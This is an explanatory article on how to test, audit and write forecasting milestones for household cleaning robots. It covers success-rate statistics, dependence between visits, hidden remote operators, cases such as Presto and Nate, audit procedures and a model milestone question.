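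A robot that fails one of 59 visits fails the test, but its true success rate could still quite plausibly be 97% or 99%. The tester can say only that the robot has not shown a rate above 95%. Forecasters should also distinguish passing the test from being good enough to pass. Someone who is certain that a 97% robot will exist should still give it only a 17% chance of passing a 59-visit test on one attempt.

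For kitchen cleaning, where 90% is a sensible threshold for first-visit success, a reasonable test would be 179 visits with at most 11 failures allowed. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would pass about four times in five. At $102 a visit, the figure from the invented case with ten robots per operator, this test would cost about $18,000 and the 630-visit test about $64,000, excluding inspectors' pay. Neither cost seems prohibitive for a company that hopes to sell thousands of robots at $20,000 each.

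### Ten visits to one kitchen

These numbers are based on the assumption that visits are independent. Repeat visits to one home usually aren't, because the robot can fail on the same dishwasher every time.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) shows how strong this effect can be even on a table. It reports a test of two shirt-folding programs, each run five times from each of five starting arrangements. The programs succeeded 72% and 80% of the time overall, but both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who used easy arrangements for one program and hard ones for the other would have wrongly found one program much better.

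Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of visits by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of visits to each home, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the results of two visits to the same home. If *ρ* is 0, the result of one visit doesn't help predict the result of the next. If it is 1, all visits to a home have the same result. With 300 visits spread over 30 homes, *m* is 10. If *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 300 visits contain about as much information as 81 independent ones.

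| How the tester spreads 300 visits | Effective sample if *ρ* = 0.1 | Effective sample if *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 homes, 10 visits each | 158 | 81 |
| 60 homes, 5 visits each | 214 | 136 |
| 150 homes, 2 visits each | 273 | 231 |
| 300 homes, 1 visit each | 300 | 300 |

More visits to the same 30 homes add little. With *ρ* at 0.3, the effective sample cannot exceed 30 / 0.3, or 100, however many visits the robot makes.

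Nobody seems to have published a value of *ρ* for household robots. The counts for the weaker shirt-folding program imply something like 0.6 to 0.75, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues repeated each arrangement as exactly as they could, while a real kitchen changes from day to day. The tester can estimate *ρ* from the results if there are enough failures. If there are none, the tester has to assume a value, and the choice makes a big difference. If a robot succeeds on all 300 visits to 30 homes, the lower bound is 99.0% with *ρ* at 0, about 96% with *ρ* at 0.3, and 90.5% with *ρ* at 1. The milestone should therefore fix a cautiously high value in advance.

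Robot researchers have begun to treat groups of trials as the unit of analysis. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 420 real-robot trials in 28 blocks. In each block, five control programs each attempted the same instruction in the same layout three times. The researchers calculated the margin of error by repeatedly redrawing whole blocks at random, not single trials. The same method would work for homes, unless the robot succeeded in every trial. Every redraw would then be perfect too, and the calculated margin of error would be zero.

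*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, has a related problem because each job starts from the state the last one left. The paper argues that the analysis should either treat the run as the statistical unit or allow for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that the usual corrections can be unreliable with few runs. The same kind of dependence arises in homes, where a robot that puts the cutlery in the wrong drawer on Monday may have trouble finding a fork on Tuesday.

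First-visit success avoids most of this, because each home supplies only one observation. Homes in one block of identical flats may still resemble each other, so the tester should spread them out. But the test then needs as many homes as visits. Even perfect first-visit records in the 30 homes of Figure's Helix 2.5 test and the 20 of Sunday's beta would have supported success rates of only about 90% and 86%.

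Simulated homes are much cheaper, and HomeLoop alone has 2,100 layouts, but they can replace only some of the real ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, describes a method that pairs real trials with simulated ones and uses the real results to correct the simulation's bias. The method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when real and simulated results are closely correlated, and none when they are nearly unrelated.

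### Looking at the results early

Vincent and colleagues advise testers to write down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before collecting any results. They warn against continuing trials just until enough good results have come in.

Checking the bound after every visit and stopping at the first pass makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a robot's true success rate is exactly 95%, and a tester announces a pass as soon as the bound exceeds 95%. The robot can pass at visit 59 with no failures, at visit 93 with one, at visit 124 with two, and so on. By visit 181, its chance of having passed at some point is about 12%, more than twice the 5% the tester thinks she is allowing. If she kept testing indefinitely, the robot would eventually pass.

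But a fixed number of visits is wasteful when the result is clear early. Sequential tests let the tester check the results as often as she likes, but require stronger evidence for a pass. One kind works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the robot's true success rate is above 95%. Each success multiplies her money by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. The bets are fair if the true rate is 95%, since 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, and lose money on average if it is lower. Ville's inequality implies that, in both cases, her chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most one in 20, so she can declare a pass whenever she gets there.

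| Failures so far | Visits needed in a fixed test | Visits needed when checking after every visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

To be free to look at the results during the test, she needs a fifth to a quarter more visits in these cases. She also has to choose the odds beforehand, and the odds used here suit a robot that succeeds about 99% of the time. She would usually lose money betting on a 97% robot at those odds. If she chose the odds for 97% instead, she would need a little over 600 visits on average for such a robot, so a close case still takes many visits with a sequential test.

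Most recent research on sequential tests for robots is about comparing two control programs. In STEP, a 2025 test from Snyder and colleagues, the tester sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of error, such as 5%. STEP spreads that risk over the possible stopping points, then calculates which combinations of successes and failures justify stopping at each. On a towel-folding task, one program succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a longer-trained version in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to detect the difference, depending on the maximum. For a robot's performance on familiar and unfamiliar versions of a spill-cleaning task (80% against 28% success), STEP needed 8 to 13 trials of each.

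In a closer comparison, a program that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68 of 100 trials with few distracting objects around and in 59 of 100 with more. None of the sequential tests could establish whether the difference was real. Snyder and colleagues estimate that establishing this would take about 500 trials, roughly ten times the usual number, if the true rates matched those results.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting approach to partial scores. Its N-SCORE test multiplies a running measure of evidence by more than 1 when the new program scores higher than the old one, and by less than 1 when it scores lower. The test stops when the measure reaches 20, for a 5% error rate. On five real tasks with a budget of 500 trials, N-SCORE with partial scores would have used 286 trials, while STEP with plain success or failure would have used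 376. In simulation, the figures were 598 and 1,280 out of 2,000. Both tests left some comparisons undecided, and the figures include the full budget for those.

Partial scores won't shorten the test, because the milestone is about finished jobs. They could help a maker decide which version of its robot to enter. N-SCORE and STEP also require independent trials under constant conditions, so neither solves the problem that ten visits to one kitchen aren't independent.

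Good design doesn't guarantee good statistics either. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators compare programs without knowing which is which, and they choose their own scenes and tasks, which gives the variety a household test should have. But according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, *RoboArena* reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per program.

### Which robot took the test

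A bound applies to one robot in one set of conditions. If the software changes halfway through the test, the results combine different versions of the robot. After their lab was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran one of their shirt-folding programs, unchanged, from four of the same arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before the reorganisation, but failed all eight afterwards. A software update could raise or lower a robot's success rate just as abruptly.

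The simplest rule is to freeze the software for the whole test. Figure did this with Helix 2.5, and Infobae adds that Figure chose the version without using results from the test homes. A maker can install an update, but the count then restarts at zero. If a ten-week test of 300 visits had weekly updates, as Sunday's beta did, each version would be tested on only about 30 visits, and a perfect week would support a success rate of about 90%.

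Makers could fairly object that customers buy a robot with its updates. A tester can instead measure the service over a stated period, updates included, and claim only the average performance over that period. That average is weak evidence of how well the latest version works. The maker must not use failures in the test homes to tune the robot for its remaining visits there. A tester can interrupt the test for an urgent safety fix but must still count the failure that prompted it.

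Robots of the same model also vary in hardware and calibration, so *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested programs on two AgiBot G2 robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials per robot on each task. Because of this variation, visits by a single robot form a cluster, just as visits to a single home do. If the correlation within each robot were only 0.05, the 120 trials of each task would give about as much information as 30 independent ones (120 / 3.95). A household tester should use at least a dozen machines, drawn at random from the production line so that the maker can't send its best one.

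The most serious selection problem arises when many companies compete. Suppose a milestone is met as soon as *any* robot passes the 59-visit test, and 20 robots enter, each with a true success rate of exactly 95%. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Retakes create the same problem, since a maker whose robot has that success rate has about a 50% chance of at least one lucky pass in 14 attempts.

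The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk by the number of attempts. With 20 entrants, each may have at most a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which raises the requirement from 59 straight successes to 117. That is a fairly modest increase, but the tester has to know in advance how many attempts there will be. If she doesn't, she can give the winner a second test in new homes, at the original standard, and count only that result.

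## Auditing the result

Someone independent of the maker has to check the counts. In the kitchen-cleaning test of 179 visits, a robot can fail at most 11 times and still pass. A maker whose robot failed 12 times could claim a pass by omitting one failed visit, and nobody could tell from the totals. Claims about autonomy are even easier to inflate, because a kitchen cleaned by a remote operator looks the same as one the robot cleaned alone.

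### People behind the automation

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2023 it told investors that the system consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to a 2025 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, those rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Agents Presto had hired abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered every order taken with the original version of its own technology. A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed an agent to enter about 70% of orders.

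The figure seems to have been selective even by Presto's own definition. In December 2023, after the investigation had begun, Presto disclosed that the average was 85% across the restaurants using its own technology and that only some of them reached 95% or more. An analyst who covered the company's shares had assumed that the published rates counted any human involvement. In January 2025 Presto accepted a cease-and-desist order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no civil penalty, citing Presto's finances and cooperation (Ropes & Gray, *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration*, 2025).

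The second case so far consists of criminal allegations against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in April 2025 that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Saniger had raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors say he restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told people the data was a trade secret. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

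Neither company made robots, but an auditor could use the same kinds of records to check a household robot. Presto employed and trained the people who entered its orders. If the allegations against Saniger are true, Nate had call-centre invoices and a dashboard showing the real rate. Presto passed on some rates from a supplier without verifying them, so an auditor needs access to subcontractors' records too.

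### Six steps

The audit procedure below is put together from practices that robot researchers, competitions and other industries already use.

| Step | Abuse it prevents | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Register the test plan before the first visit | Changing the rules, or dropping a bad trial and starting another | A dated public copy of the plan |
| Draw visits at random from the full booking list | Selected homes | Booking numbers, matched with payments |
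| Fix the software version | Choosing the best version afterwards | A digital fingerprint of the software at every visit |
| Log operator connections | Hidden operators | Connection times, matched with rotas, payroll and contractors' invoices |
| Keep inspectors from knowing who did the work | Lenient marking | Verdicts that inspectors submit before anyone opens the logs |
| Publish every failure | Discarded trials and edited video | One line of results per visit, and uncut recordings |

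Medical journals began to require registration of drug trials in 2005, partly because companies could otherwise publish only the trials that went well. One robotics competition also publishes its rules in advance. In early December, Rügemer (2025), in *RoboCup@Home 2026 Rulebook*, announced the final rules for the following year's contest between household robots, though he noted that the organisers might still adjust wording and scores. A household plan shouldn't allow even small changes like these, since adding five minutes to the time limit could reverse a close result. The public register also has to keep abandoned trials visible.

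Drawing the visits from a longer list makes it much harder for the maker to get a bad robot through the audit by deleting failed visits. A list of 1,000 first visits is realistic, since CBS News reports that Tau's pilot was open to that many households. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 visits failed. The maker doesn't know which 179 the auditor will draw, so it would have to delete about 41 failures to bring the expected number in the sample down to 11. The auditor can check for deletions by having volunteers make some of the bookings and confirming that all of those visits appear on the list. If volunteers in ordinary homes make 60 of the 1,000 bookings, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of theirs is among the 41 deleted. At the $100 that Tau charges for a one-time visit, the volunteers' bookings would cost $6,000.

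The maker also shouldn't know during a visit whether that visit will count. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution only then. A robot company could similarly send its best machine and most attentive operator to the audited homes. To prevent this, the auditor can put a camera in every home that agrees to one and draw the sample only after the robots have left.

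A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, so a maker can prove that it used the same software on every visit without revealing the software. Memmesheimer and colleagues didn't systematically record software versions in their three years of testing service robots in public places, and they acknowledge that nobody can now reproduce their results exactly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists code and model versions among the details that researchers need to document. For the simulated tests in *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting robot training data, the researchers chose the length of training in advance and tested the final version of the program, so they couldn't pick the version that scored best.

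Staffing records are a good way to detect remote operation on the scale of Presto's. If connection logs show 60 hours of remote control in a month but payroll shows 20 operators paid for 3,200 hours, the maker has to account for the other 3,140, some of which will be waiting or training. But a few brief interventions won't show up in these records. Ten interventions of 30 seconds each take only five minutes, and they could be enough to turn a failed autonomy test into a pass.

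To find those, the auditor can record the traffic through the home's internet connection and spend time in the operators' room. The traffic is hard to interpret if the robot's AI runs on the maker's servers, because movement commands then arrive constantly whether a person or a program is sending them. If the AI runs on the robot itself, the auditor can more simply cut the internet connection, including any mobile connection in the robot, for a random share of visits and compare the success rates. A robot that does equally well offline isn't relying on a distant operator, though a much lower success rate may only mean that it needs online services.

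Robot researchers already have ways to hide what is being tested. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, the person running each trial saw only an anonymous label for the control program. In a home, one inspector can judge the finished kitchen after the robot has left, while someone else reviews the video and connection logs, so the inspector can't tell whether a person helped the robot. If human cleaners do a few of the kitchens, the inspector also can't be sure that a robot was there.

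The same paper has a good example of how to handle unusable trials. Before scoring, the researchers dropped five groups of trials whose starting layout they could not reliably recreate, then reported the number and the reason. A household auditor should do the same for a visit ruined by a power cut, for example.

A log can give the wrong count even if nobody has tampered with it. In a Munich park, a litter-collecting robot logged 219 items picked up in 41 minutes. Memmesheimer and colleagues had scattered 23 items there beforehand, and the robot had collected 16 of them. Most of the rest was litter already in the park, but the robot's software had also counted some rotten leaves as cigarette butts. The log also couldn't show what the robot had missed, so nobody could calculate a success rate from it.

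The auditor should film the robot with a separate camera, keep a running clock in the picture, and publish the uncut recordings where the household allows it. This prevents the maker from cutting out a dropped plate or speeding up the footage, though the video can't show who was controlling the arms.

### Who could do it

Certification bodies have the most relevant experience inspecting remote operators. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited the programme through which Waymo's staff help its driverless taxis. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed training and working practices, watched the operation for several days, and confirmed that it followed a best practice written by an industry consortium. In its announcement, Waymo did not report how often its cars needed help. The audit assessed whether Waymo manages help properly, but a household milestone depends on how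 often the robot gets help.

Even when remote help follows a best practice, people can disagree about whether it counts as driving. Waymo says that its software controls the car at all times. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that providing even one extra input can make somebody a driver. On his reading, a car that asks for assistance could count as needing human supervision for some tens of seconds, and then as self-driving again. A household audit avoids this dispute because it already counts remote advice as an intervention.

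University laboratories are better at designing tests. In *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven universities made 612 blind comparisons on tasks they chose themselves, and a central server picked each pair of robot control programs at random. The resulting ranking was closer to the ranking from exhaustive testing than one from a conventional test with fixed tasks. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best program finishes 90% of jobs. Each program's developers also run it on their own servers, so companies can take part without handing over their models, but evaluators can't check that only software is answering. *RoboArena* didn't investigate the effect of deliberately misleading scores from evaluators.

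University panels can also be short of time and independence. Memmesheimer and colleagues assembled a panel that included both outside specialists and the leaders of the projects being tested. Each evaluation lasted one day, and each of the library robot's two success rates came from a single scored conversation.

Competition referees have years of practice in recording human help. RoboCup@Home, held in a mock apartment, forbids people to control a robot remotely, even by voice. The organisers may move furniture slightly between tests and may shift a chair or partly close a door during a test. According to RoboCup@Home (2026), each team gets its own wireless network, and the organisers disqualify teams that set up unauthorised ones. The official networks are connected to the internet, so this alone wouldn't keep out a distant operator. Tsinghua AIR's *RCC2026 Rules Manual*, which covers a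 contest for robot arms, is stricter and bans both the internet and remote human control during scoring.

The referee's score sheet for serving breakfast in RoboCup@Home (2026) is worth copying. A team loses 30 points each time a person repositions an object and 100 each time a person hands one over. If a person opens the milk, the team loses no points but misses the 400 it would have earned had the robot opened it alone. The referee and the team leader both sign the sheet. The total score is less useful for a milestone, because a robot can make up for human help by scoring elsewhere.

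The competition's referees come from a technical committee, and some of its members may have their own teams in the contest. *Rules & Regulations on the organization of the competition* (Hart, Moriarty et al., 2024) bars committee members from voting on several awards when their own team is nominated. A household audit needs a stricter rule that excludes anyone who works for or owns shares in the robot's maker or a competitor.

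Winning the German Open is impressive, but it is limited evidence of how robots would perform in strangers' homes. *Bonn's domestic service robots defend their title* (University of Bonn, 2026) reports that the winning team's robots took laundry out of a washing machine and delivered orders in an unfamiliar restaurant at the March 2026 event. The competition's mock apartment has no stairs, and teams can train with many of the objects during the set-up days.

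Consumer testing organisations, such as Consumer Reports in the US and Stiftung Warentest in Germany, have tested robot vacuum cleaners for years. They buy products as ordinary customers do, so a manufacturer can't select the machine they test. Their experience of buying this way would also make them good at placing decoy bookings. But they normally test the product itself, and would need a company's cooperation to inspect its operators' records.

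Journalists often find problems first because they don't need the company's cooperation. News Ghana's *Former Nate CEO Charged With Fraud Over False AI Claims* credits The Information with exposing Nate's reliance on people in 2022, about three years before the charges. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* recounts that The Information's sources said Nate handled 60% to 100% of transactions manually during 2021. Reporters have also tested Tau's robot by booking it without saying who they were. But a reporter usually makes only one or two visits, which can show that a robot can fail but are far too few to estimate its success rate.

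A certification body should probably run the audit, using a plan that university researchers helped to write. A consumer organisation could place the decoy bookings.

### What a safety certificate covers

A maker may already have a certificate from one of these bodies, and customers could easily mistake it for proof that the robot works. Memmesheimer and colleagues reviewed the European rules and found that they mainly support conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal and technical requirements. ISO 13482 is a safety standard for personal care robots, and IEC 63327 is one for commercial floor-cleaning machines. ISO 13849 grades the reliability of safety functions, such as stopping when the robot touches somebody.

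The panel's own safety tests were of this kind. The safety experts drove the park robot into devices that measure collision force, pressed emergency stop buttons, and checked whether the underpass robot would stop at the edge of a staircase. A household robot could pass all these tests and still fail to wash the dishes. The library robot, for example, already had the CE mark that products need for sale in Europe, but it scored only 43% in its conversation with a library visitor.

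Some standards measure robot performance, but for narrower tasks. IEC 62885-7 has tests of how well household robot vacuums pick up dust and cover a room, and ISO 18646-3 has tests of how service robots grip objects and open doors. Neither measures whether a robot finishes a whole job, such as cleaning a kitchen, or how much a person helped remotely.

A robot's safety can still depend on whether it is operating autonomously. The park robot drove itself at 0.3 metres per second, but under remote control it moved faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. A certificate for the autonomous mode may therefore not cover visits in which an operator takes over, so the auditor should check which modes were tested.

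### Cameras, secrets and fees

An audit brings more cameras and more strangers into people's homes. The auditor should get permission from every adult who lives there, let them close off rooms, and store the recordings where the maker can't use them for training. The auditor needs to publish only a visit number, the type of home and what happened. Operators deserve some privacy too, so staff numbers can replace their names in the connection logs.

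Privacy can also bias the result. Households that accept extra cameras may be tidier than average, so the auditor should publish how many refused. Households also need to be able to withdraw their data later, which could hide failures. Suppose nine visits fail and three other households withdraw all their data. If those three visits also failed, the robot has 12 failures, too many to pass. The auditor can reduce this problem by asking for separate permission to keep the verdict, so that a household can have its video deleted and its visit still counts.

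The auditor needs only connection times, staffing records and the software's fingerprint, not the robot's source code, training data or AI model, so trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they may seem. The auditor can read the most sensitive records at the maker's office under a confidentiality agreement. But the agreement has to exempt the numbers of visits, failures, exclusions and interventions. Otherwise a maker could call its automation rate a trade secret, as Saniger allegedly did.

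Checking the visits may cost more than the visits, which came to about $18,000 in the earlier example. If two inspectors each spend two hours on every one of the 179 visits, at $50 an hour, they cost about $36,000. Six hours of video per visit makes 1,074 hours, and watching it at four times normal speed costs about $13,000 more. The visits and the checks together come to about $67,000, a little more than the price of three NEOs. The decoys and the staffing review would add to that.

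The robot's maker will probably have to pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to please the maker. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Robot makers could pay into a fund before the test, and the fund would choose the auditor and pay the same fee whatever the result.

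### If every company refuses

A company might refuse an audit because its robot is bad, or because it worries about revealing secrets, being sued or getting a poor score that competitors would quote for years. A refusal is only weak evidence that the robot is bad. Figures such as Sunday's 99.8% for time without remote control are the company's own claims until somebody checks them.

Outsiders can still measure a lot without permission. They can book a cleaning service through volunteers, inspect the result and keep the receipts, which is enough to measure first-visit success and price. They can also rent a dozen NEOs for the six-month minimum, which would cost about $36,000, though they would have to check that the contract lets them take the robots to other homes.

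Autonomy is much harder to establish this way. Testers can avoid booking remote experts, watch for the lights that show when one is connected, and try the robot offline. If they see no sign of help, they should report only that they saw none, because they haven't seen the operators' records. Large buyers have a better chance of getting those records. A landlord or care provider ordering 500 robots can make an audit a condition of the purchase.

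## Writing, forecasting and resolving a complete milestone

An auditor can only check a robot against rules written in advance. The milestone below combines first-visit success, a limit on human help, a human cleaner's price and an independent audit in one set of rules. It is an example, and someone with a different decision to make would change its numbers.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, settle edge cases in advance and plan for the possibility that a data source disappears. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A household robot test takes months, so the auditor has to do nearly all the work. Anyone else should be able to resolve the question by comparing a few totals in the audit report with the milestone's limits.

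### The model wording

*Before 2030, will an audited robot service do three household chores on the first visit, mostly without human help, at a human cleaner's price?*

The question resolves Yes if one company's service meets all these conditions in a registered test:

1. All test visits take place before 1 January 2030 (UTC), and the auditor publishes the results by 30 June 2030.
2. The company sells robot visits to the public at advertised prices in at least five cities of more than 500,000 people. It makes at least 3,000 visits there during a test period of up to six months. Its published exclusions rule out no more than 20% of the households that ask for a first visit.
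3. Each test visit is for one of three jobs: cleaning a kitchen after a meal, tidying a bedroom or folding a load of laundry. A written acceptance standard, published before the first visit, defines a finished job of each kind.
4. The auditor draws 300 first bookings at random, 20 for each job in each of five cities, after the booked time has passed. Each is for a different unseen home.
5. At least 279 of the 300 jobs meet the standard and satisfy the customer after the first visit. No more than 12 of the 100 jobs of any one kind fail.
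6. No more than 21 of the 300 visits include a human intervention, remote or on site.
7. In each city, one accepted job of each kind costs the customer no more in total than the middle of three all-in quotes from local cleaners for doing all three jobs in one visit. The company's prices also cover its own cost per accepted job, including operators, travel, repairs and damage.
8. Damage during the 300 visits costs no more than $600 in total. None of the service's visits during the test period causes a fire, a flood or an injury that needs medical treatment.
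9. The company does not choose the auditor, who registers the plan before the first visit, sees the full booking list and the operators' records, and publishes one line of results per visit. The robots run the same software throughout.
10. If anyone has registered an earlier or competing test, a pass counts only after the same service passes again in 300 new homes.

The auditor's published figures decide the question. If no service has met the conditions by 30 June 2030, it resolves No.

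### Why 21 failures, and how the answer moves

The test should show that the true rate of first-visit success is above 90%. If the true rate were exactly 90%, a robot would have a 4.6% chance of failing 21 or fewer of 300 visits and a 7.0% chance of failing 22 or fewer. To keep the risk of a lucky pass within 5%, the test can therefore allow at most 21 failures. This requires an observed success rate of at least 93%, and at 93% the lower confidence bound is 90.1%.

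| Visits | True rate to show | Most failures allowed | Chance that a 95% robot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 90% | 12 | 80% |
| **300** | **90%** | **21** | **95%** |
| 600 | 90% | 47 | Over 99% |
| 300 | 85% | 34 | Over 99% |
| 300 | 95% | 8 | 3% |

A good robot rarely fails a 300-visit test by bad luck, so doubling the number of visits adds little. Changing the threshold matters far more, because a robot with a true success rate of 95% almost always passes at 85% or 90% and almost never at 95%. The 90% threshold is Rivière and Denain's estimate of what would open a large consumer market.

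Parallel Forecast uses the term "failed parameter tuning" for a question whose author picks values that leave little uncertainty. Its example is a question about when machines could do 100% of jobs. The date for 99.999% might be very different, because machines might be unable to do a few odd jobs, such as underwater basket weaving, for uninteresting reasons. A household threshold of 100% would have the same flaw, since a single jammed dishwasher across 300 homes would decide the result.

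The limit of 12 failures for any one job stops a robot from passing on the strength of easy chores alone. Suppose a robot never fails at bedrooms or laundry but fails at one kitchen in five. It would pass about 65% of the time without the limit, but only about 3% of the time with it. The cities have no such limit because, with only 60 visits in each, the robot could fail just once per city and still show a success rate above 90% there.

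The acceptance standard can matter as much as any of these numbers. By the earlier estimate, Sunday's robot would finish about 87% of its loads without a bad fold, which fails the milestone. If the standard allowed one bad fold per load, the same robot would pass easily, with about 99% of its loads accepted.

The limit on visits with human help is also 21, set on the same statistical basis, so a pass shows that more than 90% of visits would need no intervention. If the failed visits and the helped visits are all different ones, the robot still completes 258 of the 300 jobs (86%) autonomously. A limit of zero would be too strict, because a robot that needs help on one visit in 100 would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 visits without any. A limit of 150 would allow a service that depends on its operators every day.

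The cap on exclusions controls how many households the result covers. With a 20% cap, a robot that just passes would satisfy about 74% of all the households that asked (0.93 × 0.80). With a 60% cap, that could fall to 37%.

Prices for small jobs are hard to compare because cleaners often charge for a minimum time. If a cleaner charges $85 an hour with a one-hour minimum, three separate bookings cost $255, but all three jobs in one visit might cost about $150. Households that hire a cleaner would normally choose the single visit, so the model uses its price as the benchmark. If the benchmark were three separate quotes, the robot company could charge 70% more and still pass.

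The $600 damage limit averages $2 a visit. That is $104 a year for a household that books once a week, which seems tolerable. For a robot that stays in the home and does five chores a day, $2 a chore would be $3,650 a year, so a milestone for robots that people own needs a much lower limit.

Because 300 visits are too few to show that serious accidents are rare, the model counts every visit the service makes. 3,000 visits without a serious accident would show a rate below one in 1,000. A service whose true rate was one in 10,000 would still have about a 26% chance of failing because of at least one accident in those visits. Someone who thinks that too harsh could allow one accident and require about 4,740 visits.

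The deadline matches Barnett's question on Manifold, so forecasters can compare their answers. With a deadline at the end of 2027, the question would mostly test whether a company could open in five cities and complete an audit in a year.

### Weaker versions on the way

A single demanding milestone can stay at No for years while robots improve a great deal. Forecasters can ask about weaker versions at the same time, each adding one requirement to the last:

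| Version | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| One chore | 93 of 100 first visits accepted for any one of the three jobs, in at least one city | Operators on every visit, any price |
| Supervised service | The full 300 visits in five cities, with at least 279 accepted | Operators on every visit, any price |
| Subsidised service | No more than 21 visits with a human intervention | Any price, including free |
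| Full milestone | Prices that match a cleaner's and cover the company's costs | |

Every version requires the audit, unseen homes and damage limits, though the one-chore test has only a $200 damage limit and sets no minimum number of visits.

A service that passes any version also passes all the weaker ones. To ensure this, the one-chore test requires 93 successes in 100 visits, although a bound above 90% would need 96. A service that just passes the full test has 21 failures across three jobs, so its best job has at most seven. The lower threshold gives weaker evidence, since 93 successes show only that the true rate is above about 87%.

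The versions are nested, so a forecaster's probabilities must not rise as the versions get closer to the full milestone. Giving 20% to the supervised service and 25% to the subsidised one is a mistake, regardless of the outcome.

The steps could reasonably go in a different order. A company might match a cleaner's price and cover its costs while each operator looks after five robots and helps on most visits. On this ladder, that business would count only as a supervised service. A forecaster who cares more about cleaners' jobs than about autonomy should put the price requirement before the intervention limit.

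### How the evidence of late 2026 scores

Each mark in the next table is for the service or test that comes closest to that condition:

| Condition | Closest evidence by early December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| On sale to the public in five cities | X Square sells visits in Beijing and Shenzhen | Not met |
| 3,000 visits in six months | Tau had done a couple of hundred cleanings at most by November | Not met |
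| Exclusions of at most 20% | Tau takes selected applicants, but the share it refuses is unknown | Not reported |
| All three jobs | Figure's robots made beds, folded towels and collected toys, but cleaned no kitchens | Not met |
| Unseen homes | Figure used 30 and Sunday 20 | Met |
| 300 homes drawn at random | Figure chose its 30 homes | Not met |
| 279 of 300 accepted on the first visit | Figure's robots completed 56% of trials | Not met |
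| At most 21 visits with human help | Sunday gives the share of time under remote control, not the share of visits | Not reported |
| A cleaner's price per accepted job | Gatsby charges $150 a visit, but its acceptance rate is unknown | Not reported |
| Prices that cover costs | No service publishes its costs | Not reported |
| Damage of at most $600 | No service publishes a total | Not reported |
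| No serious accidents in 3,000 visits | No service has a long enough public record | Not reported |
| Independent audit | The companies' own figures and a few journalists' visits | Not met |
| One software version throughout | Figure kept its models fixed | Met |

Two of the conditions have been met, both by companies that weren't selling cleaning visits. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* calls Figure's model a research milestone, not a consumer robot on sale. Infobae reports that Figure set aside its "unseen" test objects before the experiments began, and that an AI model, with people reviewing its work, checked that none of them appeared in the task training data. An auditor could run the same check with photographs of the test homes.

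The companies that do sell visits rely more on people. Hu (2026), in *China’s X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*, says X Square's machines are no match for human cleaners, and a cleaner who works alongside one told AFP that it "reduced the workload a bit". Tau's robots can vacuum, mop and wipe surfaces. With a person's help they can also make beds, clean toilets and load a dishwasher, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*.

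Reports disagree on some basic facts. TecnoAndroid says Tau's visits are free in exchange for the footage, but *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) gives a price of $30 an hour, which matches Tau's published prices. TecnoAndroid also counts only about 100 cleanings, by eight robots in about 160 hours. Other reports give higher numbers, but these are also far too small for the full test.

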